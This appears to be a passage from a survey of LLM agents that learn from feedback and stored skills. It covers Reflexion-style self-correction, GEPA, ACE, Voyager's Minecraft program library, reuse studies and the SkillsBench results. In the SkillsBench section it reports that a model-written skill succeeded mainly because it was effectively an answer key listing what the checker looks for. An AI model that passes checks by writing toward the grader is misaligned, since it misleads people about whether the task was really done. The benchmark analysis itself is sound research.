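Changing the same number of answers at random would have raised the score slightly more than the first review did. Each question had only two options and the models started below 50% accuracy, so a random change was more likely to fix an error than to spoil a right answer. The models changed 724 of 2,480 answers, or 29%. Changing that many at random would have fixed about 440 errors and spoiled about 284 right answers.

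In one case, a small model scored zero on a programming test, and the agent wanted to try a larger one. The fault was in the scoring program, which never extracted the answers. Claude Opus 5 first chose the larger model, then questioned the scoring and switched to the researcher's plan. On its second review, it switched back to the larger model for a reason that the project's code contradicted.

Sun and colleagues mostly kept cases where model responses had varied, so these rates don't apply to research decisions in general. The cases do show that strong models can still reason themselves out of a correct answer when they have no decisive check.

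### Lessons carried from one task to the next

Unlike Reflexion, several later systems keep their lessons when a task ends.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses written reflection to improve the instructions for a whole class of tasks. The program runs the current prompt on a few training tasks and collects a score for each, along with text such as compiler errors or the requirements an answer failed to meet. A model reads these records and rewrites the prompt. The program runs the new prompt on the same tasks and discards it if the score hasn't improved. It tests the remaining prompts on a separate set of tasks and keeps building on any that do best on at least one task, so that it doesn't lose prompts with unusual strengths.

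One prompt for HotpotQA began as a single-line request for a second search query. After training, it included advice that applies to many questions: if the first search finds the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the next query should name the region.

Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average, using as few as one thirty-fifth as many attempts. But GEPA needs training tasks that a program can score, and its gains come partly from discarding bad revisions, whereas Reflexion adds each lesson to the next prompt without testing it first.

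*Agentic Context Engineering*, or ACE (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), keeps a growing list of short notes. One model call attempts a task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns them into new notes. Each note has counters that track how often it helped or misled the agent. Ordinary code adds the notes to the list and removes duplicates, so no model rewrites the whole list.

This design addresses a failure the researchers saw when testing an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. When the system's notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without notes.

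ACE raised accuracy on AppWorld by up to 17.1 points using only the results of running the agent's code, without correct answers. Ablations showed that the separate call for drawing lessons, the repeated passes over the training tasks, and the small updates each contributed to the gains. The results of running code are imperfect external evidence, because code that runs without an error can still do the wrong thing. ReasoningBank relies on weaker evidence. A model judges which of the agent's attempts succeeded before it extracts strategies from them, so its mistakes can become lessons for later tasks.

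*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) has agents revise both their notes and the procedure for writing them, and reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts.

### Training an agent to recover

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, use written lessons to train a model so that it no longer needs them. They built 557 simulated tool environments and made the tools fail at random, copying the failures from a collection of 24,510 real error messages. Nine models attempted tasks in these environments. Another model then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and used the comparisons to write 1,170 rules for recovering from common mistakes.

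The program then rewinds a failed attempt to just before its first mistake, shows the model the relevant rule, and lets it continue. If an automatic check confirms that the model has completed the task, the program saves the continuation as a training example with the rule removed, so that the model learns to recover without being given the rule. Other training examples cover restarting with a better plan and responding to a user's correction. A final stage of reinforcement learning uses tools that sometimes fail.

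All versions below use Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The first score is an average over five tool-use tests, and the second is for customer-service tasks with faulty tools or confusing users.

| Version | Tool use | Tasks with faults |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 40.2 | 20.2 |
| Reflexion | 44.7 | 23.3 |
| NoisyAgent, trained with faulty tools | 43.4 | 37.6 |
| EnvScaler, trained in simulated environments | 50.9 | 27.1 |
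| Agent-Reflex | 58.6 | 45.9 |

Reflexion helped a little on average, but it lowered the score on VitaBench, one of the five tests, from 11.4 to 6.8. Training helped much more, though reflection accounts for only part of that gain. Agent-World, the best rival trained without reflection, scored 53.6 on tool use, so most of the improvement over the unchanged model was possible without reflection. Removing the examples of recovery after a mistake lowered the score on tasks with faults from 45.9 to 41.3, the largest drop from removing any one component. Every stage depends on a program that can check whether the agent completed the task.

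### The part of Reflexion's claim that survives

Shinn and colleagues were right that an agent can keep what it learns from feedback as text, without any change to the model's weights. GEPA and ACE extend this from repeated attempts at one task to new tasks of the same kind. The evidence is much weaker that a model can reliably diagnose its own failure when it is told only that it was wrong, or given no feedback at all. Training has improved this ability, especially where answers are easy to check, but when strong models review answers to questions of judgment, they still change many right answers to wrong ones.

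Written lessons remain most useful to someone who can't retrain the model but has tests or detailed error messages. Olausson and colleagues' results suggest that this person should first ask for several different drafts before using model calls to explain and repair the failures.

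## Voyager: a growing library of programs in Minecraft

Voyager, the Minecraft agent by Wang and colleagues, stores finished programs for use in later tasks, whereas Reflexion stores written lessons.

A Minecraft world consists of blocks, which players dig up and turn into tools. Better tools let players mine better materials. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone one can mine iron ore, and an iron one can mine diamonds. The game has no set goal, so Voyager's prompt tells the language model to "discover as many diverse things as possible".

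### From a proposed task to a stored program

Voyager first prompts GPT-4 for a task, a step Wang and colleagues call the automatic curriculum. The prompt describes the agent's inventory, equipment, health, hunger and position, along with nearby blocks and creatures, the type of terrain and the time of day. It also lists the tasks the agent has completed and failed. GPT-4 must suggest one task that is new but not too hard, in a fixed form such as "Craft [quantity] [item]". GPT-3.5 adds background by generating questions about the game, such as what a player can find in a sparse jungle, and answering them.

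For example, crafting a stone shovel takes one piece of cobblestone and two sticks. Given this task, GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for how to do it. Voyager computes an embedding of that suggestion together with any messages from the game, and retrieves the five stored programs whose descriptions match it best. GPT-4 then receives the task, the agent's state and these programs, and writes a JavaScript function.

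The agent runs the function in the game. In the paper's example, the first version fails, and the game log shows that the agent needs two more sticks for the shovel and two more planks for the sticks. GPT-4's next version counts the sticks, gets planks if there are too few, and makes the sticks and then the shovel. GPT-4 also receives errors from the JavaScript interpreter. When it tried to craft an "acacia axe", the interpreter returned an error because no such item existed, and GPT-4 changed the program to make a wooden axe from acacia planks.

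After each round, a separate GPT-4 call performs self-verification, using the task and the agent's new state to judge whether the agent has succeeded. If the agent has failed, the same call also produces advice. In one worked example in the prompt, the agent has planks and sticks but no wooden pickaxe. The sample answer is that the agent had enough materials but didn't craft the pickaxe, and it includes the number of planks and sticks to use.

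If GPT-4 judges the shovel task complete, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program, and Voyager stores the program under the embedding of that description. Otherwise, GPT-4 revises its code using the messages and the advice. After four failed rounds, Voyager adds the shovel to its list of failed tasks and moves on to a new task, although GPT-4 may propose the shovel again.

Stored programs can call one another, so GPT-4 doesn't have to write out every step of a long task each time. One published program for smelting iron calls another that makes a furnace, and one for catching fish calls another that makes a fishing rod.

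The loop resembles Reflexion's method for programming, but Voyager's messages come from the game, not from tests the model wrote. Checking an inventory for a shovel is also much easier than writing a program to make one.

### What the researchers supplied

Voyager controls its character through Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library that can, for example, find a path to a given position and walk there. Voyager doesn't look at the screen or press keys. Wang and colleagues wrote eight basic actions on top of Mineflayer: exploring until some condition is met, mining, crafting, placing a block, smelting, killing a creature, and moving items into or out of a chest. GPT-4 needs only one line of code to mine three pieces of cobblestone. The crafting action looks up the recipe, and if ingredients are missing, the game log lists them.

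The description of the agent's surroundings includes information that an ordinary player wouldn't see on the screen, such as the name of every block type within 32 blocks. *ADAM* (Yu and Lu, 2024) tested how much this matters on three location-dependent tasks. With the extra information, Voyager found a river in two of three attempts and gathered a log near a river in one of three, but never smelted iron near grass. Without it, Voyager failed every attempt at all three.

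The researchers also made the game more forgiving. If the character dies, it revives nearby with everything it was carrying. The program also picks up the crafting table and furnace after each piece of code runs. At the start, GPT-4 receives only the most basic information when it chooses a task. Details such as health, hunger and time of day are added after 15 completed tasks.

The prompt forbids tasks that involve placing, building, planting or trading, because the text description often doesn't show whether they succeeded. Voyager therefore mostly attempted tasks that were easy to check. In a separate demonstration, people watched the game and either gave feedback or broke the work into steps. With this help, Voyager built a house and a Nether portal, which leads to another part of the game.

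GPT-4 had also learned a lot about Minecraft in training. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, divide the discovery of a tool into coming across its parts, recognising what they can make, and using the result. They apply this to Voyager's search for rotten flesh. The agent has to meet a zombie and kill it, but it doesn't have to work out that zombies drop rotten flesh, because GPT-4 had already learned this. Voyager "discovers" an item when it first obtains it, even if the model already had the relevant facts about the game.

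### 63 items in 160 iterations

Wang and colleagues measured progress in prompting iterations, each of which is one round of asking the model for code and running it. They gave each method three runs of 160 iterations and counted the different items it obtained.

| Method | Items in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 63, 58, 67 | 63 |
| AutoGPT | 11, 22, 25 | 19 |
| Reflexion | 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
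| ReAct | 4, 4, 2 | 3 |

The headline figure of 3.3 times as many items compares Voyager with AutoGPT, the best of the other methods. The ratio is 3.2 (188 to 58) in the published lists of items and 3.1 in the abstract of the 2024 journal version by Wang and colleagues. These differences hardly matter, because Voyager's worst run still found more than twice as many items as AutoGPT's best. Even with only three runs, luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

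The researchers also recorded how many iterations each method needed to make its first tool from each material. The numbers in brackets show how many of the three runs succeeded.

| Method | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) |
| Reflexion | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) |
| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 (3/3) | 94 ± 72 (3/3) | 135 ± 103 (3/3) | – (0/3) |
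| Voyager without its library | 7 ± 2 (3/3) | 9 ± 4 (3/3) | 29 ± 11 (3/3) | – (0/3) |
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 (3/3) | 11 ± 2 (3/3) | 21 ± 7 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |

The claim that Voyager reached milestones "up to 15.3× faster" comes from the first column (92/6 ≈ 15.3). The ratios for stone and iron are 8.5 and 6.4. All three ratios compare rounds of code, not time or money, and leave out the extra model calls Voyager makes to choose tasks and check results.

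AutoGPT's average of 92 has a spread of 72, which suggests that one slow run had a large effect. The published item list from the first run supports this, because it contains no tools even though the table counts all three runs as having made them. The iron figures also conflict with the 160-iteration limit. If three runs of at most 160 iterations average 135, none can be shorter than 85, so a spread of 103 is impossible. At least one AutoGPT run must have continued past the limit, probably the first. If so, the other two runs took an average of at most about 58 iterations to make a wooden tool, and Voyager was at most about ten times as fast.

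The diamond result comes from one run out of three. That run's list of items includes a diamond sword but no diamond pickaxe.

Other researchers have roughly reproduced Voyager's early progress. Yu and Lu reran it with GPT-4 Turbo and reached the first three levels in 8, 10 and 27 steps. Two of their three runs also found diamonds, which is easier than making a diamond tool. Smyth and Suglia (2025), in *VoyagerVision*, used GPT-4o and needed 11, 19 and 25 iterations for wooden, stone and iron pickaxes. One of their three runs didn't reach iron within the limit of 30 iterations. They suggest that the original prompts may have contributed to the slower progress with the newer model.

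### How the other methods played Minecraft

Wang and colleagues adapted ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT to Minecraft and told all three to explore the world and get as many items as possible. Voyager's curriculum broke a similar goal into a series of small tasks, but ReAct and Reflexion had to write code for the whole goal at once.

This probably made some of their other features less useful. For example, the Reflexion version had the same self-verification step as Voyager, but the goal of getting as many items as possible can never be completed. The ReAct version didn't receive error messages from the interpreter.

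AutoGPT broke the goal into smaller ones, but it treated each as complete if the code ran without an error. In the stone shovel example, the missing sticks produced a message in the game log, not a program error, so AutoGPT could have moved on without a shovel. A simple inventory check would have prevented this, and the comparison doesn't show how well AutoGPT would have done with one.

Yu and Lu's results show how much these choices matter. They connected the same three methods to their own set of actions and added some of their own techniques for working out what each action did, so their agents were quite different from Wang and colleagues' agents of the same names. All three methods now made wooden tools in at least two of three runs, after about 50 to 60 steps. However, AutoGPT never made an iron tool, whereas Wang and colleagues' version made one in every run.

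### Tasks, checks and the choice of model

Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of Voyager and counted the items again. The last column shows item counts calculated by applying the reported changes to the full system's average of 63.

| Change | Reported effect | Approximate number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Random tasks in place of the curriculum | 93% fewer items | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 writes the code in place of GPT-4 | GPT-4 found 5.7 times as many | 11 |
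| No self-verification | 73% fewer items | 17 |

With random tasks, Voyager found about as few items as ReAct and Reflexion, even though it still had its library and all its feedback. A sensible order of tasks was therefore essential. But the random version drew each task from a list of 101 items that Voyager had obtained, so the agent could be told to get iron armour before it had any wood. Almost any reasonable order would have done better.

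Voyager also tests a fixed list of ten tasks, from mining three logs to mining a diamond, which did worse than the automatic curriculum. This isn't a strong test either, because the list was designed to reach a diamond, while the score counted how many different items the agent obtained. A better control would be a simple rule that picks any item the agent doesn't have but could make from materials within reach. The rule would need a table of recipes but no language model, so comparing it with the automatic curriculum would show how much GPT-4's judgment adds.

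Removing self-verification took away both the advice on how to fix the code and the signal to stop. Every task therefore took four rounds, even if the first attempt had worked, which allowed at most 40 tasks in 160 iterations. The full system can move on after one round. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, so it is unclear how much of the 73% loss came from missing advice and how much from wasted rounds.

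Many of these checks don't need a language model. If the task is to mine three logs, ordinary code can count the logs in the inventory. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to avoid writing a checker for every new task, which doesn't show that the model's judgment was needed. In their ablations, self-verification was more useful than the other two kinds of feedback, game messages and program errors.

The choice of model made a bigger difference than the choice between Voyager and AutoGPT. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 for writing code, while GPT-4 still chose and checked the tasks, cut the number of items Voyager collected by a factor of 5.7. *MindForge* (2024) ran Voyager on three open-weight models, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 3.1-8B. They struggled even to collect a single block of dirt or wood, while GPT-4 always succeeded. Voyager's architecture couldn't make up for gaps in a model's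 knowledge. In one case, an agent running on Mistral-7B failed to collect dirt because it was wrong about which tools it needed, and the self-verification step didn't correct it.

### What the library added

The skill library is Voyager's best-known idea, but it made little difference early on. The agent needed 6, 11 and 21 iterations to reach wood, stone and iron tools with the library, and 7, 9 and 29 without it. The difference for iron is only about as large as its standard error (√(7²/3 + 11²/3), or 7.5 iterations). The diamond result is no better as evidence, because only one of the six runs made a diamond tool. That run had the library, but there was an even chance of that if the library had no effect.

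The library's benefit appeared later in the runs, when the version without it tended to level off and the full system kept finding new items. This makes sense because a wooden pickaxe takes only a few lines of code, while later items need long chains of steps that stored programs can shorten.

Wang and colleagues then tested the library in a new world. They emptied the agent's inventory and gave it four tasks it hadn't done before, with a limit of 50 iterations. GPT-4 broke each task into smaller goals for both Voyager and AutoGPT.

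| Method | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1/3) | 30 (1/3) | – (0/3) | 30 (2/3) |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2/3) | 30 ± 9 (3/3) | 27 ± 9 (3/3) | 26 ± 3 (3/3) |
| Voyager | 19 ± 3 (3/3) | 18 ± 7 (3/3) | 21 ± 5 (3/3) | 18 ± 2 (3/3) |

The library reduced the average number of iterations on all four tasks, from a range of 26–36 to 18–21. The evidence is strongest for the compass, where the difference is large compared with the spread. AutoGPT had no successes in 12 attempts without the library and four successes with it, so the stored programs were useful to an agent that hadn't written them.

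Even without any stored programs, Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts, so the library mostly made it faster at things it could already do. Doing each of the four tasks once with the library saved about 43 iterations in total. At that rate, if later tasks were the library's only purpose, it would take about 15 such tasks to save the iterations spent building a library that took 160.

The new tasks closely resembled old ones. In one of its three original runs, Voyager had already made a diamond sword and a clock. A diamond pickaxe needs the same two materials as the sword, and a compass has the same recipe as a clock with iron in place of gold. The experiment therefore shows that programs can carry over to a new map and to similar items, but not whether they can carry over to different kinds of problem. Later studies have examined more closely whether agents reuse what they store.

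The task breakdown may also have affected the results. MineDojo, the project that published Voyager's code, warns users that GPT-4's list of smaller goals is occasionally illogical and suggests generating a new one if it looks wrong. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers regenerated any lists in their own test.

### Invented items and faulty programs

GPT-4 sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as crafting a copper sword or a copper chestplate, which didn't exist in the game. Its code tended to use cobblestone as fuel, although cobblestone doesn't burn in Minecraft, and sometimes called functions that the researchers hadn't provided. The game or the interpreter could catch such errors, but each one used up part of the budget. In other cases, the agent got stuck and never produced a working program.

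Self-verification could miss a success. In one case, GPT-4 didn't count the spider string an agent was carrying as evidence that it had killed a spider. Such a mistake wastes a few rounds on a finished task. Accepting a failed program as a success is worse, because the program then goes into the library and later tasks may rely on it.

Wang and colleagues didn't report how often this happened. Smyth and Suglia checked for it by hand in their version of Voyager, which gives GPT-4o screenshots and asks it to build simple structures. GPT-4o marked 20 of 50 attempts as successful, but two of those, both pyramids, had failed. The original agent avoided building tasks, and its inventory checks were probably more reliable than judging a structure from a screenshot.

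A program can also complete its task, pass the check and still be faulty. One skill printed in the Voyager paper turns logs into planks. It looks for a log in the inventory and records the type of wood. If there isn't one, it mines a log but doesn't update the recorded type, so it tries to craft planks of an undefined type and fails. The program works whenever the agent already has a log, which may be why it passed.

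Another printed skill equips an iron pickaxe without checking whether the agent has one, although the prompt tells GPT-4 not to make strong assumptions about the inventory. Self-verification tests a program once, in whatever situation the agent is in, so it can't find this kind of fault. The researchers didn't rerun stored programs from different starting points, and it's unknown how much of the library was faulty.

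### What "lifelong learning" covered

Wang and colleagues call Voyager a lifelong learning agent, but in the experiments it learned for 160 iterations in one world. Voyager works on a task for at most four rounds, so it could attempt between 40 and 160 tasks in that time. The test in a new world used a finished library, and a comment in MineDojo's example code describes running the agent this way as "not learning".

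The Voyager paper also argues that the library reduces catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities as a neural network trains on new ones. Voyager can't forget in that way, because the model's weights never change and the programs stay in storage. But if the search doesn't find a program, the agent can't use it, and the effect on the task is the same as if it had forgotten.

The Voyager paper tests the program search on 309 samples. The right program came first 80.2% of the time and was among the top five 96.5% of the time. The second figure is a good result, since Voyager puts five programs in the prompt. The paper doesn't test whether accuracy falls as the library grows, or measure how many tasks failed because the right program was missing. The names of the printed skills suggest that, over a longer lifetime, an agent could collect many programs with nearly identical descriptions,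 which could make the library harder to search. The printed skills include mining ten blocks of one type, catching five fish, and a second version of a program for smelting five pieces of iron.

All of these experiments used Minecraft's normal rules, which GPT-4 had learned in training. Yu and Lu changed the crafting recipes so that some of what it had learned was wrong. Voyager and the other methods they compared got no further than raw iron. Their own agent still found diamonds, because it learns recipes by experiment, removing one item at a time and checking whether an action still works. But Yu and Lu didn't adjust Voyager's feedback messages to the new recipes, so the messages could mislead Voyager, and the result probably exaggerates its weakness.

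To rule out prior knowledge, Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues labelled everything in their game with random letters. The player has to open a set of locked doors and can either search for the keys one by one or combine the right two parts into a machine that produces them. Larger models generally won more often but didn't always build the machine more often. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 built it less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

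## Whether stored skills are reused and transfer

A growing skill library shows that an agent keeps finishing tasks, but not that it learns from them. The agent may never call a stored program again, or may call one that saves no work. A stored program may also help only as an example in the prompt, which the model imitates when writing new code. In that case, any working program of the same kind might have helped as much.

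### Measuring reuse

The simplest way to check for reuse is to count calls to each stored program. A program counts as reused only when it appears in the solution to a second task, because calls within the task it was written for show only that it was useful once.

Counting how often an agent calls stored skills doesn't show whether the calls help. To test that, researchers have to remove the library and let the agent use the same number of tokens in other ways, because writing, storing and retrieving skills takes model calls that could have been used for more attempts. Testing the agent on tasks unlike the ones that produced the skills shows how far the skills transfer. Voyager's ablation gave the agent the same number of iterations with and without the library, but not the same number of tokens. Its new tasks also closely resembled the old ones.

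### One lemma in 20,000

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, counted reuse in two systems that solve mathematics problems. One of them, LEGO-Prover, writes proofs that the program Isabelle can check. It stores the lemmas (small intermediate results) that it proves so it can use them in other problems. It stored more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 appeared in the prompts for the final, successful attempts. Exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. A looser search for the lemmas' names found six that appeared in two solutions and none that appeared in three.

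TroVE, the other system, answers each question by writing 15 Python programs and submitting their most common answer. Five ignore the library, five create a new function for it, and five use a stored function. After 3,201 questions, the libraries held 15 functions. Correct solutions reused two of them, three times in total. One checks whether a number is prime and the other whether it is a perfect square, and a model can easily write either from scratch.

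Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then stopped TroVE from using its library but still let it write 15 programs per question. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, with statistically significant gains in two. In number theory, it rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. They conclude that TroVE's advantage over simpler methods came from voting among many answers. When they prevented LEGO-Prover from sharing lemmas between problems, it solved only one fewer problem out of 12. They suggest that its gains came from retrying failed lemmas within a problem, although 12 problems are too few to settle this.

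The test problems may partly explain the limited reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues think the questions TroVE answered were too varied for reuse to help much, and that Python's standard libraries already covered what the questions had in common.

### The cost of an attempt

LEGO-Prover's creators had argued that many lemmas were useful as reference examples even if the model didn't copy them. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested this by measuring how much of a lemma they would have to change to find it inside a solution:

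d = (words deleted + words replaced) / (words in the lemma)

A lemma's distance from a solution, *d*, is 0.2 if eight of its ten words appear in the solution in the right order. Lemmas the program put in the prompt were closer to the solution than lemmas it left out, so the model used them. But when the researchers counted only lemmas that resembled parts of two different solutions, the advantage disappeared. The lemmas were apparently too specific to help with a second problem.

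They also compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that asks the model for a proof directly. One LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much as one Draft-Sketch-Prove attempt with GPT-4o, and 14 times as much with o3-mini.

| Model | Direct prompting | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, all test problems | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
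| GPT-4o, a fifth of the problems | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, a tenth of the problems | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

LEGO-Prover's apparent advantage with the two stronger models disappears when costs are equal. Faulty skills can't explain the result, because Isabelle had checked every lemma in the library.

Better organisation may make lemmas more reusable. *DreamProver* (2026) groups related theorems and derives more general lemmas from each group. It solved 76 problems with this library, compared with 55 without a library and 61 with retrieval similar to LEGO-Prover's. Without the grouping, the library grew so large that useful lemmas were hard to find, and the system solved 53. A badly organised library can therefore be worse than none, though these counts don't account for cost.

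### Agents that write their own programs

Web tasks offer more chances for reuse than competition mathematics, because many of them begin with the same steps on the same site. *SkillWeaver* (2025) has an agent explore a website and propose skills to practise, such as using a site's tool for identifying pills. The agent turns its successful steps into Python functions, then tests and debugs them. This raised the success rate by 39.8% in relative terms, so an agent that had completed 20% of its tasks would complete about 28%.

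Weaker agents gained 40% to 130% from functions that stronger agents had written, so the functions transferred between models. However, part of the gain may come from the stronger model's better understanding of the site.

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025) describes a similar method, ASI, which extracts functions from completed tasks and runs them to check that they work. Some of these functions apply widely, such as one that searches for reviews. Another opens a page of marketing reviews by clicking links with particular names, so it works only on sites with those links.

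*Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether such programs save money. In its system, SpeedRunner, GPT-5.4 mini plays 200 episodes of a simulated environment. After every ten episodes, a coding agent searches the logs for repeated failures and adds, rewrites or deletes functions. In BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows written instructions, SpeedRunner's success rate was nearly 100%, compared with about 67% for a ReAct agent, and it used about an eighth as many output tokens per episode. ASI, which only adds functions, became more expensive as its library grew. The measure appears to leave out the cost of SpeedRunner's 20 rounds of revision, which would make the full saving smaller.

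The same paper tests transfer by having agents learn from 200 science tasks about electricity and then switch to tasks about classification. At the switch, every method fell back to roughly the score and cost of an agent with no library. The skills had helped with new electricity tasks but hardly at all with classification.

After the agents had learned the second kind of task, the researchers retested them on electricity tasks. SpeedRunner scored 3.3 points lower than before and cost 27.1% less, while ASI scored 4.4 points higher and cost 40.6% more. By then, SpeedRunner had about 40 functions and ASI about 160.

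Huang and colleagues also ran a version of Voyager in Crafter, a simple survival game inspired by Minecraft. They measured the density of its function library, which is the share of possible calls from one stored function to another that exist in the code. Voyager's density was 0.0005 and SpeedRunner's was 0.149, which the researchers take as a sign that Voyager hardly reused its functions. The measure exaggerates the difference because density falls as a library grows. If every function calls two others, the density is 0.05 in a library of 40 functions but 0.002 in a library of 1,000. It also counts calls written in the code, not calls the agent made while playing. The experiment's rules also put Voyager at a disadvantage because they didn't let it retry a failed task from the same state.

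### Agent Skills

In October 2025, Anthropic introduced Agent Skills, a format for giving agents written procedures. Each skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a one-line description, followed by instructions. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. The agent uses the descriptions to decide which skills to open, much as Voyager used embeddings of its programs' descriptions to choose which programs to retrieve.

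By the spring of 2026, *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had counted about two million skills in public collections. In a large sample, 60% contained only a SKILL.md file, so most skills are instructions rather than programs.

SkillsBench tests whether such skills help on 87 professional tasks, from cybersecurity to finance. A program checks each result. Averaged over 18 combinations of model and agent software, the success rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with skills that people had selected and reviewed. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7 points). In one task, the agent had to identify flood risks from river-flow records. The skill named the statistical method that the US Geological Survey uses, and success rose from 1.9% to 68.5%.

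These gains are probably larger than a typical user would see. The reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the skills they chose averaged 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. The benchmark also has no control in which the agent gets irrelevant text of the same length.

Even with this selection, skills lowered the score on 13 of the 87 tasks, often by steering the agent towards a more complicated method than it needed. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) found that some of the SkillsBench skills explain things agents can already do. In a travel-planning task, for example, the skills gave instructions for running scripts that the agent could understand by reading the code.

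### Skills that models write for themselves

The same benchmark tested whether models can write their own skills. In one session, the model received a task and instructions to write skills for it without solving it. In a new session, the model attempted the task using those skills.

| Agent software and model | No skills | Model's own skills | Skills selected by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
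| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The models did worse with their own skills than with none. The survey *SoK* (2026) reports a much smaller loss, 1.3 points, but that figure comes from an earlier version of the benchmark.

Li, Liu and colleagues looked for the reasons in a few runs with unusually large differences. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skills. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skills took effort away from the task. Other skills stated errors as fact. One gave the measurements in a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agent calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. (The benchmark's checker now accepts that reading of the data.) The clearest success came from a skill that was effectively an answer key, because it listed the exact items the checker would look for.

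These explanations don't account for the whole 11-point loss. An agent that never opens its skills should do about as well as one without any, so unread skills can't explain the loss. Missing runs could account for only 1 to 3 points. The rest must come from harmful skills or some other difference between the conditions.

The experiment also provides little evidence about learning from experience, because the models wrote their skills before attempting the task, whereas Voyager stored a program only after it had worked. *Skill∞* (2026) begins with a generic skill and improves it automatically. On SkillsBench, its skills reached 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for skills selected by people, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for a model's unrevised skills. The improved skills were specific to each task, so this is good evidence for refining a skill that an agent will need repeatedly, but weaker evidence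 that the skill would help on other tasks.

### Games with altered rules

In *Orak* (2025), a Minecraft agent that stored and retrieved successful code scored 71, while one that used reflection and planning scored 50. Stored code helped there, but the model also had the recipes in advance.

Yu and Lu's test with altered recipes shows how much this knowledge mattered. The table gives how many steps each agent took to make its first wooden tool, with successful runs out of three in brackets.

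| Agent | Normal recipes | Altered recipes |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 51 (2/3) | 91 (2/3) |
| Reflexion | 60 (3/3) | 76 (2/3) |
| AutoGPT | 49 (2/3) | 82 (2/3) |
| Voyager | 8 (3/3) | 95 (2/3) |
| ADAM (Yu and Lu's agent) | 23 (3/3) | 28 (3/3) |

Voyager lost its large lead over the first three agents. Misleading feedback about the new recipes may have slowed it, but much of its early speed in the normal game evidently depended on GPT-4's knowledge of Minecraft.

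In *Mars*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) changed the rules of Crafter in a similar way. In one world, mining stone produces diamonds and building a table uses up two of them. They tested a skill library modelled on Voyager's, along with ReAct and Reflexion, and every method scored lower than in the normal game. Their own agent did better by combining the skill library with a step in which the model wrote down general rules about the world.

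Changing only the names in a game doesn't rule out prior knowledge. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised noughts and crosses by replacing the symbols and by turning the board into a number puzzle with the same structure, but models often recognised the game from its rules.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with 20 new games whose rules are hidden and often strange. In one, a player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. Agents play each game five or ten times, and the paper compares ways of carrying experience forward. The method most like a skill library is Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts reusable routines from successful games.

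| What the agent keeps | Average score, Claude Opus 5 | Average score, Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.6 | 31.9 |
| Routines from successful games | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Reflexion's lessons | 48.8 | 40.4 |
| Full record of earlier games | 48.2 | 48.0 |

Routines helped little, perhaps because an agent that doesn't know the rules has few successes to learn from. The full record also includes failures, which the agent can reinterpret later. In half of the games, the rules stayed the same between attempts but the characters, objects or layout changed, and agents could learn more slowly there.

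Current models still have trouble learning rules that contradict what they learned in training. *SciGame* (2026) tests whether models can discover scientific laws, some of them deliberately altered. On one set of altered laws, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose only from 9.7% to 16.7% when it could gather observations adaptively.

### When a library earns its cost

If an agent can complete its tasks either way, a library saves tokens when

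N(ps − r) > B

Here *N* is the number of future tasks, *p* is the share of them in which a stored skill helps, *s* is the number of tokens it saves each time, *r* is the number of tokens used per task to search and read the library, and *B* is the number used to build and maintain it. Suppose a library takes 500,000 tokens to build and 1,000 per task to search, and a skill saves 10,000 each time it helps. If skills help with 30% of tasks, the library will have saved as many tokens as it used after 250 tasks. If they help with 10%, it never will, because searching uses as many tokens as the skills save.

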